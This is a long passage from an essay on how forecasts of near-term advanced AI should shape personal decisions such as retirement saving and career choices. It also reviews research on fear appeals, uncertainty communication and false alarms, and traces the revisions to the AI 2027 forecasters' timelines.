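People's savings can show what they really expect. Tobes titled an essay *No-one in my org puts money in their pension*, and Soares hasn't added to his retirement account in a decade. On November 18, 2026, in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, Annapurna asked other readers of the forum LessWrong whether the recent shift to shorter timelines had led them to save less, work less or start on their bucket lists.

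Whether saving for a pension makes sense depends partly on the chance that the money will be worthless. Suppose $1,000 put into a pension today triples after inflation in ordinary futures, which would take about 28 years at a real return of 4% a year. Suppose also that with probability *p* it ends up worthless, because everyone is dead or nobody needs money. The expected payout is $3,000 × (1 − *p*), which is more than the $1,000 saved as long as *p* is below two-thirds.

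| Chance that the savings end up worthless | Expected payout from $1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | $2,700 |
| 35% | $1,950 |
| 50% | $1,500 |
| 67% | About $1,000 |
| 80% | $600 |

Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of a bit more than 10% is therefore far below the point at which saving stops being worthwhile. Soares, who thinks humanity will more likely than not be gone within ten years, could easily put *p* above two-thirds by the time he would have retired. His decision not to save is consistent with his forecast, but it would be a mistake for most people who find his arguments worrying.

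The calculation also ignores that people need their savings in ordinary futures. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement*, asks readers to imagine living on the average retiree's Social Security check of $2,095 a month. If an extra dollar would be worth twice as much to a poor retiree as it is to the same person today, the break-even point rises from two-thirds to five-sixths. Tiarsmith also warns about losing an employer's matching contributions. If the employer adds a dollar for every dollar saved, the payout doubles, and with both adjustments saving is worthwhile until *p* reaches eleven-twelfths. Someone replying to Annapurna similarly argued that a person with an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%, in which they have their whole life ahead of them.

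Savings could also be worth more than usual in some futures. If AI makes human labor nearly worthless but leaves property rights intact, people who own shares may do very well, while people who live on wages may not. Another reply to Annapurna argued that anyone who fears a "permanent underclass" has a reason to save more. A one-in-ten chance that the money grows tenfold would by itself give an expected payout equal to the sum saved.

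A person who may have only a few good years left might get more from spending $1,000 now than the calculation assumes, and someone with expensive debts should usually pay those off before saving. People can also stop saving for a while and start again, but this costs more than it seems to, because the earliest contributions have the longest time to grow. With the same 4% return, someone who planned to save a fixed amount every year for 30 years will end up with about 26% less if they skip the first five years, and about 47% less if they skip the first ten.

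### Study, careers and children

The same approach helps with choices about study and work, though these are harder to reduce to one number. Suppose the office worker who was thinking about nursing would need three years to retrain, at a cost of $60,000 in fees and lost pay. If nursing then pays $20,000 a year more than whatever office work is left, the worker recovers that cost after three years on the job. The worker therefore needs to know how likely it is that hospitals will still be hiring human nurses in six years. A forecast of when AI will become a superhuman coder doesn't provide that probability, because an AI might write excellent software long before a robot can turn a patient over in bed, and even then hospitals and regulators would take time to change.

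A degree can also be worth having for reasons other than a future salary. Someone who spends four years studying an interesting subject among friends has spent them well, even if AI makes the qualification useless. The argument is much weaker for an unpleasant course taken only to get a job in 2035, and a person with a short timeline has good reason to avoid such a course.

Decisions about having children are different because a childhood is valuable while it is happening, not only for what comes later. One person might think that a happy child's life would not be a mistake even with a 30% chance of catastrophe, while another might be unable to bear bringing a child into that danger. People who agree on timelines can still disagree about this, so better forecasts won't settle it.

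Waiting to see what happens also carries a risk. A woman of 36 who puts off pregnancy until she is 41, and finds that 2031 looks much like 2026, may no longer be able to have the child she wanted. If she would want a child in an ordinary future, she should weigh that risk alongside the frightening possibilities. There seems to be no good research on how AI timelines affect these decisions. Hickman's climate survey found that many young people were hesitant to have children, but it didn't track whether they later had them.

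### Planning only for the shortest timeline

Other people make the opposite mistake to the fatalist's, treating the earliest plausible date as certain and working as though nothing after it could matter. An organizer in the movement to pause AI describes volunteers who lose patience with protests, which start small and take a lot of cooperation, and prefer to imagine a viral post or video that changes everyone's mind within days. The organizer suspects that some of them keep repeating "three years" to themselves, believing they only have to keep going until they either succeed or die. Some are so burnt out that they start to see an upside to dying.

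When the organizer defended a strategy that would take three to six years, one reader asked whether that meant giving up on the possibility that AI arrives sooner. The organizer asked whether the people in a hurry were doing anything about that possibility, or just panicking and talking themselves out of work that would take too long.

Both had a point, and a probabilistic forecast shows how to weigh them. In the earlier invented forecast, the milestone had a 42% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, so a three-year project starting at the end of 2026 has a 58% chance of finishing first. It is a better choice than something that takes only a few weeks if it would do more than about 1.7 times as much good (1 ÷ 0.58). A well-organized campaign could easily be that much better than a viral video. A ten-year project would need a much larger advantage.

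The earliest dates deserve some extra weight. If AI becomes dangerous in 2028, only people who are already working on the problem can do much, whereas if it becomes dangerous in 2035, people who haven't yet heard of the problem will have had years to help. This justifies having some people work on plans for 2028, but not having everyone do so, or having anyone work at a pace they can't keep up until 2029.

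Sarah, who writes the newsletter Longer Ramblings, describes moving between a Fast World, which has only a few years left, and a Slow World, in which there is always next year. She argues that people trying to reduce the danger from AI should work in the Fast World but not live there. She says she can bear the Fast World only for minutes or hours at a time.

One of Sarah's reasons is practical. People who think time is running out may take whatever is available now, and end up with "money you wish you hadn't spent" or worse regrets. They also miss opportunities that take longer to produce results. Her other reasons concern other people. Someone who lives in the Fast World may look at commuters, or at a teenager planning to study computer science, and feel only pity for them. Sarah thinks this is arrogant, and that it would look even worse if the forecast proved wrong.

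Sarah admits that the Slow World is a form of denial and says she wants to delude herself thoroughly. She may not need to delude herself to make plans, since a person who puts the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 30% can still book a wedding for 2029. The wedding will more likely than not take place, and it would be worth planning even at lower odds. But when a friend gets engaged, Sarah also wants to imagine the couple's decades together without a silent countdown, because she thinks that is what being happy for them involves.

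## What frightening messages do

When Sarah puts the Fast World out of her mind at a friend's engagement, she is controlling her fear rather than the danger. Health psychologists have studied that choice since the 1950s, often to learn why a warning about lung cancer persuades one smoker to quit and another to change the channel. They call a message that tries to scare people into protecting themselves a "fear appeal". A short-timeline forecast can have the same effect even if the forecaster only meant to inform.

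### Controlling the danger or the fear

*Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (Witte, 1992) proposed the extended parallel process model, one of the field's leading theories. According to the model, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems trivial or unlikely, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they become afraid and then judge whether a protective action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).

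| Perceived threat | Perceived efficacy | Predicted reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High or low | Ignores the message |
| High | High | Controls the danger, for example by fastening a seat belt |
| High | Low | Controls the fear, by avoiding the subject or denying the danger |

Suppose someone reads an article that says AI will probably kill everyone by 2030 and offers them nothing to do about it. If they don't believe the forecast, the perceived threat stays low despite the severity of the harm, and the model predicts that they will shrug it off, as many people apparently did with the early dates in Menon and Zhang's experiment. A reader who does believe it is frightened and has no way to act, so the model predicts that they will stop following news about AI or decide that the whole thing is science fiction.

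These two readers can be hard to tell apart because both may call the forecast science fiction. The model implies that giving them both something useful to do would help distinguish them. The frightened reader would have less need to deny the danger and should become more willing to believe in it, while the unconvinced reader would have no new reason to. Researchers could use this test on A. Nobody's claim that most people reject the case for extinction because it overwhelms them, though none seem to have done so.

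According to ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a short summary of the theory, fear appeals can backfire if they don't explain how to reduce the risk. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that including such an explanation makes fear appeals more effective.

### How well fear appeals work

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The experiments compared the attitudes, intentions or behavior of people who received a frightening message with those of people who received a milder one or none. On average, the frightening message moved people 0.29 standard deviations in the direction it recommended. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received it was more persuaded than 61% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect.

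Frightening people is much easier than persuading them. In the 71 samples where researchers asked people how afraid they were, the frightening messages raised fear by one standard deviation.

Messages that included an efficacy statement, telling people that the recommended action worked or that they could do it, had an average effect of 0.43. Messages without one still had a positive average effect of 0.21. Tannenbaum and colleagues also divided the studies by audience, message type and recommended action, and found no category in which fear appeals reliably made things worse.

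In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, very frightening messages did about as well as moderately frightening ones. The estimated difference was −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24, so extra fear could still help or hurt somewhat. If the result holds for AI, a writer who has already said that AI could kill everyone gains little by describing drones hunting people down.

A positive average can also include messages that backfired. The results varied far more than chance would explain, and the published figures imply that the true effects had a standard deviation of very roughly 0.5. If so, about a quarter of them were below zero, even though no category had a negative average. In one small study about bulimia, a frightening message had an effect of −0.60 when it gave people little reason to think they could act and 1.40 when it gave them more. Each of those figures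 comes from only 22 people, so the true values are probably less extreme.

### Why the critics disagree

Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok reached a less encouraging conclusion in 2013. They included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured behavior, and very few qualified. They found that more threatening messages changed behavior only when efficacy was high, with an effect of 0.31 based on six comparisons. When efficacy was low, such messages seemed to make behavior worse, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

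Part of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence. Tannenbaum and colleagues gained precision by including results on attitudes and intentions, but people often don't do what they intend to do. Peters and colleagues concentrated on behavior, which left them with so few studies that one or two new ones could change the answer.

The two groups also meant different things by low efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether a message contained an efficacy statement, which is not the same as whether its readers felt able to act. Most people already know that vaccines work and where to get one. That may be why, in one study they included, a frightening message about tetanus did about as well without an efficacy statement (0.59) as with one (0.52). Fear appeals without such statements can therefore work on average, even if fear does nothing for people who think they are helpless.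 By 2018 both sides broadly agreed that frightening messages have small effects at best on people who doubt they can act, unless something raises their confidence, but they still disagreed about whether the messages do harm.

*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined the two parts of efficacy separately, using 158 comparisons involving 19,736 people. Fear appeals influenced intentions and behavior more when they said that the recommended action worked. Telling people that they were capable of doing it made no detectable difference, and neither did casting doubt on whether the action worked. The last result is surprising if hopelessness makes people reject a warning.

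Perhaps people don't become confident just from being told to be in a leaflet. A 2014 meta-analysis by Paschal Sheeran and colleagues compared experiments that raised people's confidence both that the action would work and that they could take it with experiments that raised neither kind of confidence. The difference was very large, at 0.98, but it rested on only seven studies.

For AI, response efficacy is usually the harder part to supply. Almost anyone can email a senator, but people doubt that it will do any good. Instead of telling them that "it only takes two minutes", a campaigner would probably do better to describe the volunteer in Arizona whose meeting with a state representative was followed by a bill. But nobody can honestly promise that a letter will work as reliably as a tetanus shot, and exaggerating what it can achieve would mislead people just as exaggerating the danger would.

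### "Doom and gloom" in 63 countries

Climate change is more like AI than tetanus is, because no one person can prevent it. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message meant to arouse negative emotions about the consequences of climate change. A control group read a passage of literature.

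Afterwards, participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies to limit it, and said whether they would share a climate tip on social media. They could also have real trees planted by doing a tedious task, searching pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. They earned one tree for each page they completed, up to eight.

| Outcome | Effect of the "doom and gloom" message | Best result among the eleven |
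|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change, out of 100 | Between no clear change and a 2.3-point rise | +2.3, from making climate change feel closer |
| Support for climate policy, out of 100 | Lower among people with low or moderate belief | +2.6, from writing a letter to a future generation |
| Willingness to share a climate tip | +12.1% | The same message |
| Trees planted, out of 8 | Fewer | None did better than the control group |

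Belief in climate change already averaged 85.7 out of 100, which left little room for any message to raise it. Policy support fell among people with lower belief, which is more worrying for anyone who wants to use fear to win over doubters.

The fall in tree planting could mean that fear made people feel helpless. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that after reading about an overwhelming problem, people may have thought planting a few trees was futile, which is roughly what Witte's model would predict. But the interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so participants may just have run out of patience. The impatience explanation is supported by the fact that writing a letter to a future generation also reduced tree planting, even though that exercise wasn't designed to frighten anyone. After the researchers adjusted for time, five of the eleven interventions increased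 tree planting, but the "doom and gloom" message was not one of them.

Participants were deciding whether to share a tip that eating less meat and dairy could greatly reduce the emissions from a person's food, not whether to share the gloomy message itself. The rise in sharing therefore suggests that worried people are more willing to pass on advice about what to do. It doesn't explain why alarming posts such as Jacob Coxon's spread so widely.

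The gloomy message increased sharing but reduced tree planting, even though people who were willing to share the tip also tended to plant more trees. A campaigner who looked only at shares would have thought the message a great success. Counts of visitors to *AI 2027* or of people who saw Coxon's posts could mislead in the same way.

Two of the other interventions are also relevant to AI. One corrected people's mistaken ideas about how many others shared their views, and had no effect on belief, policy support or willingness to share. This suggests that publicizing polls about AI may not be enough to get quiet people talking. The other gave people reasons to think that collective action works. It raised support for climate policy, mainly among people who already had at least a moderate belief in climate change. This is some evidence that a message can raise support by strengthening people's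 belief that action can work, without first frightening them.

Experts did not reliably predict these results. In a linked study, behavioral scientists and members of the public predicted how the interventions would affect the American participants. The scientists were more accurate than the public on belief and policy support, but on tree planting neither group was more accurate than simple rules such as assuming that no intervention would work.

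### Messages about AI

Critics such as Lennard argue that talk of an AI apocalypse distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in the study mentioned earlier, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which consisted of three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about bias, misinformation or job loss.

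The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* that such claims of distraction are usually false. He objects to Hoes's description of the warnings as "sci-fi doom", but adds that any bias this revealed would have worked against the study's finding. The experiments don't completely settle the dispute. Although one person can worry about two things, newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time, so warnings about extinction could still crowd out other problems.

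Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, not action. The closest thing to a test of which AI messages might move people to act comes from the Seismic Foundation, a campaign group whose staff led the study in which existential risk did worst. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages.

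This method is good at ranking messages but can't show how well any of them works. The 18 messages would still be ranked from first to last whether all of them or none of them would persuade people to sign a petition. The study had no comparison group that saw no message, and it didn't give anyone a real petition to sign. Three messages per theme is also a small sample of what a campaigner could say. Mental health would have scored about average, but a single line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt "what's even real anymore" pulled its score down.

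Trippenbach and colleagues partly blame the poor result for existential risk on people's fear of death. They cite terror management theory, which holds that people reminded that they will die defend their self-esteem and cling to their existing beliefs. But Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions drawn from this theory in a meta-analysis that included 89 samples with messages mentioning death, and none held up. Efficacy may explain the result better. Smokers warned that smoking kills also learn how to avoid dying of it, whereas people warned about extinction often have nothing they can do.

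Another explanation from Trippenbach and colleagues is that people struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. The 1983 film *The Day After* seems to be a counterexample, because it affected public opinion about nuclear weapons even though no full nuclear war had happened. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions of people still remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If they are right, the 2026 attack on Hugging Face may have made a loss of control over AI easier to imagine, and existential risk might do better if someone repeated the test.

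The jobs theme did best. People in focus groups cared a great deal about losing work to AI, but many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position, and they rarely connected the danger with politics. In terms of Witte's model, they had found a way to control the danger, but not the one the campaigners wanted.

People can also agree with a frightening statement without doing anything about it. In the 2023 poll that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% of American voters agreed with a one-sentence statement on extinction risk, written by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. YouGov ran the poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. Yet Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when they rose amid news coverage of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Searches are a crude measure of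 interest, but the statement doesn't appear to have led many people to look for a policy to support.

### From health warnings to AI

Most research on fear appeals concerns dangers that people can reduce for themselves. About 200 of Tannenbaum and colleagues' 248 samples were about health, and only 13 were about the environment or society. The average effect in those 13 was 0.24, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.45, so fear appeals may work about as well for shared problems as for personal ones, or hardly at all.

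Quitting makes a smoker safer even if every other smoker carries on, but campaigning for a treaty on AI makes someone safer only if enough other people do the same and governments respond. To believe that campaigning works, people have to trust many strangers as well as the argument, and telling them to in a leaflet isn't enough to create that trust.

The action a message recommends also matters. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.43 for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 for repeated ones, such as exercising. A frightening message about AI may therefore be better at getting people to comment on a bill than at getting them to stay active for years. But the one-time actions that are easiest to ask for, such as signing a petition, may also achieve the least.

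Short-lived effects would be a particular problem for a forecast about 2030, which people may have to act on for years. In about 80% of the samples, researchers measured a message's effect on the day people received it. Effects were no smaller in samples measured more than two weeks later, but there were only 27 of these.

Health campaigners also usually know what they want people to do. People who fear AI disagree about whether to pause it, regulate it or build a safer version first, and others think slowing down is the greater danger. Researchers count a fear appeal as successful when people move toward the action it recommends. A forecaster who only wants people to have accurate beliefs needs a different measure, because a message could prompt the recommended action and still mislead people by convincing them that doom is certain.

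Researchers could fairly easily test Witte's model directly on AI. They would randomly assign people to read either a frightening forecast or a neutral text, with or without evidence that a particular action works, and then give everyone a real chance to take that action. In the meta-analysis, an efficacy statement raised the effect of fear from 0.21 to 0.43. If the difference were as large for AI, an experiment with four equal groups would need about 2,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Menon and Zhang recruited nearly that many for their experiment on dates.

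## Dates, probabilities and forecasts that miss

Even a forecaster who only wants to inform people has to choose whether to present their beliefs about AI as a story, a single year or a set of probabilities. Readers react differently to each, and the choice also affects how foolish the forecaster will look if a predicted year passes and nothing happens.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the superpowers would suspend relations. The typical answers were 0.14% to the first question and 0.47% to the second, but two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

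Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known example, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination, and 85% of them thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Some may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist, but that can't explain the forecasters' answers, because none of them saw both questions. People make the mistake less often when they think in counts. On a question about heart attacks, 65% of students made it when asked for percentages, but only 25% did when asked how many men out of 100 fitted each description.

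An extra detail can make a story more convincing by supplying a cause, as the invasion of Poland did. In *AI 2027*, China steals the leading American company's model, the theft tightens the race, and the tighter race makes the company reluctant to slow down. Each event makes the next easier to believe and may also make it more likely, but adding an event can never make the whole story more likely. Sempere's five steps at 80% each give 33% only if the steps are independent. If the first has an 80% chance and each later step has a 95% chance once the one before it has happened, the whole chain has a 65% chance.

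In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the writers faced a tradeoff between a vague forecast, which is more likely to come true, and a specific one, which gives people something to examine and build on. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the goals the AIs have in the story, even though the team thought those goals were the most likely.

Choosing the most likely event at every point doesn't solve the problem. Lifland imagines a 3% chance each month that something very strange will happen. In any one month the best guess is that it won't, but over three years the chance of at least one is 67% (1 − 0.97³⁶), so a story without any would be too normal. Whichever strange event the writer picks will still be improbable, and critics can fairly point that out.

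Critics who find one scenario implausible can wrongly conclude that the overall risk is low. Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a 2% chance. The total risk is 20%, and completely refuting one of the ten lowers it only to 18%. The biological weapon in *AI 2027* may be unlikely, but that alone is weak evidence about the overall danger.

Nobody seems to have tested whether the story makes readers overestimate that danger. Researchers could ask one group for the chance that AI will take over by 2030, and another for the chance that China will steal an American model and AI will then take over by 2030. If the second group gave a higher average estimate, it would be making the same mistake as the forecasters in 1982.

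### The year in the title

The team wrote two endings for AI 2027 partly because it feared that a single one would make it look too confident, but the title made it look more confident. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when work on the story began in January 2024, but it had moved to 2028 by publication. Moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of rewriting, so the team kept the original dates and gave its later medians in a footnote.

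Lifland told AXRP that the name "AI 2027" led people to focus on the date more than the team had expected, and that some were annoyed if 2027 wasn't the writers' median forecast. But he thought many readers had moved in the right direction, towards believing that AGI could arrive quickly.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists both men's medians up to January 2026. The last row of this table applies the change of about a year and a half that the group announced in April.

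| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest estimate | About 2070 (in 2018) | 2060 (in 2021) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal found faults in the model behind the dates. Their criticism contributed to the first change after publication, in July 2025, when Lifland moved his median back two years. He had corrected the model and seen evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down. He accepted several of titotal's points but rejected the argument that this kind of forecasting has little value.

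In January 2026 newspapers reported that forecasters had pushed back their dates for advanced AI. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that AI would probably be able to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project objected that several such reports compared an old mode (the most likely year) with a new median and attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by less than three years, and the most likely year was still about 2028 or 2029. The group admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians or new modes prominently, and changed its website to show Kokotajlo's figures first.

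Readers can also misjudge the time between two events by subtracting one median from another. Lifland's medians were about 2032 for an AI that could replace a company's programmers and 2035 for AGI, three years apart. But his median for the gap between the two events was about 15 months. Both forecasts include a small chance of very long delays, which pushes the later median back by more than the typical gap.

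The dates then moved earlier in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" New test results had persuaded Kokotajlo that time horizons were doubling every four months, not every five and a half as previously estimated. The dates moved slightly earlier again in August, and by November the group's medians were back near the story's original year.

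The August update also clarified what the dates mean. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Some of its forecasters had already assumed this, but others may not have. The change is sensible, but it makes comparisons with the earlier dates less exact. It also means that if governments slow AI down in 2027, a late arrival won't count against the forecast.

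Changing a forecast isn't necessarily a sign of failure. If Kokotajlo could have predicted in January that he would prefer a later date by the summer, he should have adopted the later date in January. Good forecasters therefore can't know which way their next change will go, and someone who makes the date a year later every year is ignoring a pattern. The group's changes since 2025 don't have that pattern. But its medians moved nearly three years later and then about three years earlier within 20 months, so they are a poor basis for any plan that depends on the exact year.

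Kokotajlo kept his audience despite the changes. On September 30, 2026, he testified to a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, according to the AI Futures Project.

### Admitting uncertainty

Forecasters may give a single year because they fear that a range will make them look ignorant. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found that this fear is mostly unjustified if the forecaster states the uncertainty in numbers. The paper reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and one on the BBC News website with 1,531.

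In the first experiment, some participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence explaining that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Pooling the four online experiments gave these average effects, in standard deviations:

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
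|---|---|---|
| A range around the estimate | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence in words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

A small loss of trust in the number is reasonable, since readers have just learned that it is uncertain. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced it. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a range seems precise enough to keep people from mistaking uncertainty for incompetence.

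On the BBC website, readers who saw that unemployment was "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought the 3.9% figure less certain but did not trust it significantly less. People's attitudes to immigration did not affect how they reacted to uncertainty about immigration figures. Putting "estimated" before a number did not make people think it more uncertain, so a forecaster who writes "AGI by an estimated 2030" probably conveys no doubt.

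*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar result for COVID-19 statistics, with 10,519 participants. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source.

All these figures described the present or the recent past, and people may react differently to uncertainty about the future. The ranges were also much narrower than those in AI forecasts. The range for unemployment extended about 5% on either side of the estimate, whereas Kokotajlo's January 2026 range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195. Someone who sees a range that wide may conclude, largely correctly, that nobody knows the date.

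People also take words such as "likely" to mean different things. In 1951, American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. They had all agreed on the phrase, but when one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Forecasters may also worry that disagreeing with one another will reduce the public's trust in them. In *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions* (2021), Su, Burgeno and Joslyn had 349 students read two snow forecasts and decide whether to close schools. On a six-point scale, trust in a forecast averaged 3.51 when it proved accurate and 2.40 when it didn't. Disagreement between the two forecasts did not significantly reduce trust overall, and it made the students more cautious.

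Su and colleagues describe earlier experiments suggesting that people lose some trust in a forecaster who changes a forecast, but much more in one who turns out to be wrong. If this applies to AI, forecasters who learn that a date is wrong should revise it openly. But the students learned the next day's weather within minutes, while people who read an AI forecast may wait years to find out whether it was right.

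### Crying wolf

Valentine, who urged people to consider chilling out in 2028, also worried that *AI 2027* might be crying wolf and lead people to ignore later warnings. The closest experimental evidence comes from weather forecasts.

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, asked students to imagine they had to keep a town's roads free of ice. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000. Salting therefore saved money, on average, whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. A computer program advised most of the 354 students, and its threshold for recommending salt varied between groups. The temperature fell to freezing on 18 of the game's 60 nights.

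| Lowest chance of freezing at which the program advised salting | Warnings | False alarms | Freezes without a warning | Cost of always following the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

The best advice was a false alarm nearly two-thirds of the time. When a precaution does much less harm than it prevents, most of a good warning system's alarms will be false. Likewise, if AI researchers correctly gave a 10% chance of disaster on ten separate occasions, we should expect no disaster on about nine of them.

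Students given the highest rate of false alarms trusted the warnings less, followed the advice less often and made worse decisions than those given the 64% rate. But lowering the rate from 64% to 60% made no significant difference. Showing the probability of freezing along with the advice improved both the students' decisions and their willingness to follow it. It also raised their average trust slightly, from about 2.5 to 2.7 on a six-point scale.

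In an earlier version of the game, students who saw probabilities made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more than students who saw only a forecast of the night's low temperature, and a run of less accurate forecasts did them less harm. But when the chance of freezing was 17–23%, just high enough to make salting worthwhile under that version's penalties, students who saw the probability salted less often than those who saw only a temperature. Apparently, a chance of about one in five seemed too small to act on. People could make the same mistake with Hubinger's estimate of a bit more than 10%, so a forecaster who gives a low probability of disaster should also explain which precautions would still be worth taking.

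Researchers who ran a similar game found that flat instructions to take precautions were especially vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect, because they conveyed a certainty the forecaster didn't have. Forecasts that combined a probability with a recommendation kept most of the advantages of each.

Outside the laboratory, the evidence is mixed. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. They estimated that, with other factors held constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%. But they did not observe whether people ignored the warnings, and areas with many false alarms may have differed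 in ways the analysis missed.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people what they had done after recent tornado warnings. The false-alarm rate in a person's county helped predict whether they had taken protective action, but did not predict how common they thought false alarms were. This is puzzling because the cry-wolf explanation seems to require that people notice the false alarms.

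Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), found no such effect on behavior in surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the false-alarm rate in a person's county nor the number of warnings predicted whether they took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act, perhaps because cautious people pay more attention to all warnings.

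Lim and colleagues cite LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment as evidence against a cry-wolf effect, relying on the finding that a small reduction in false alarms made no difference. LeClerc and Joslyn considered it evidence for the effect because a very high false-alarm rate did make a difference. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms can weaken later warnings, but less reliably than in the fable.

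The effect can still be strong in particular places. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the town of Carnation, where the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time an alarm sounded and waited for residents who didn't come. One resident said next time she would wait to find out whether the alarm was real.

It is hard to know whether AI forecasts are more like the alarms in Carnation or the tornado warnings. Many people never learn that a tornado warning was false, but if 2027 ends without a superintelligence, newspapers will report it. On the other hand, a tornado warning means sheltering for an hour or so, and few people who heard about *AI 2027* did anything as disruptive as leaving home. Someone who changed careers because of it may mind a missed date much more than someone who watched a video.

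### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI. In 2021 one group predicted that by June 2022 the best AI would score about 13% on MATH, a test of competition-level math problems. The actual score was 50%. Lifland had also badly underestimated progress on this test, and in July 2022 he moved his median forecast for AGI from 2060 to 2050.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panels had a similar surprise in the spring of 2026, when they forecast how long a software task AI could complete by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes at the required 80% success rate. With more than seven months to go, AI had already passed the public's median forecast and come within 20 minutes of the experts'.

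A forecaster who works at METR had the same experience, described in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). On January 14 the forecaster predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best model at the time could handle tasks of about five hours. In February METR estimated that a new model could handle tasks of about 12 hours, and the forecaster raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours. The new guess may be too high, because by METR's estimate the true figure for the new model could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

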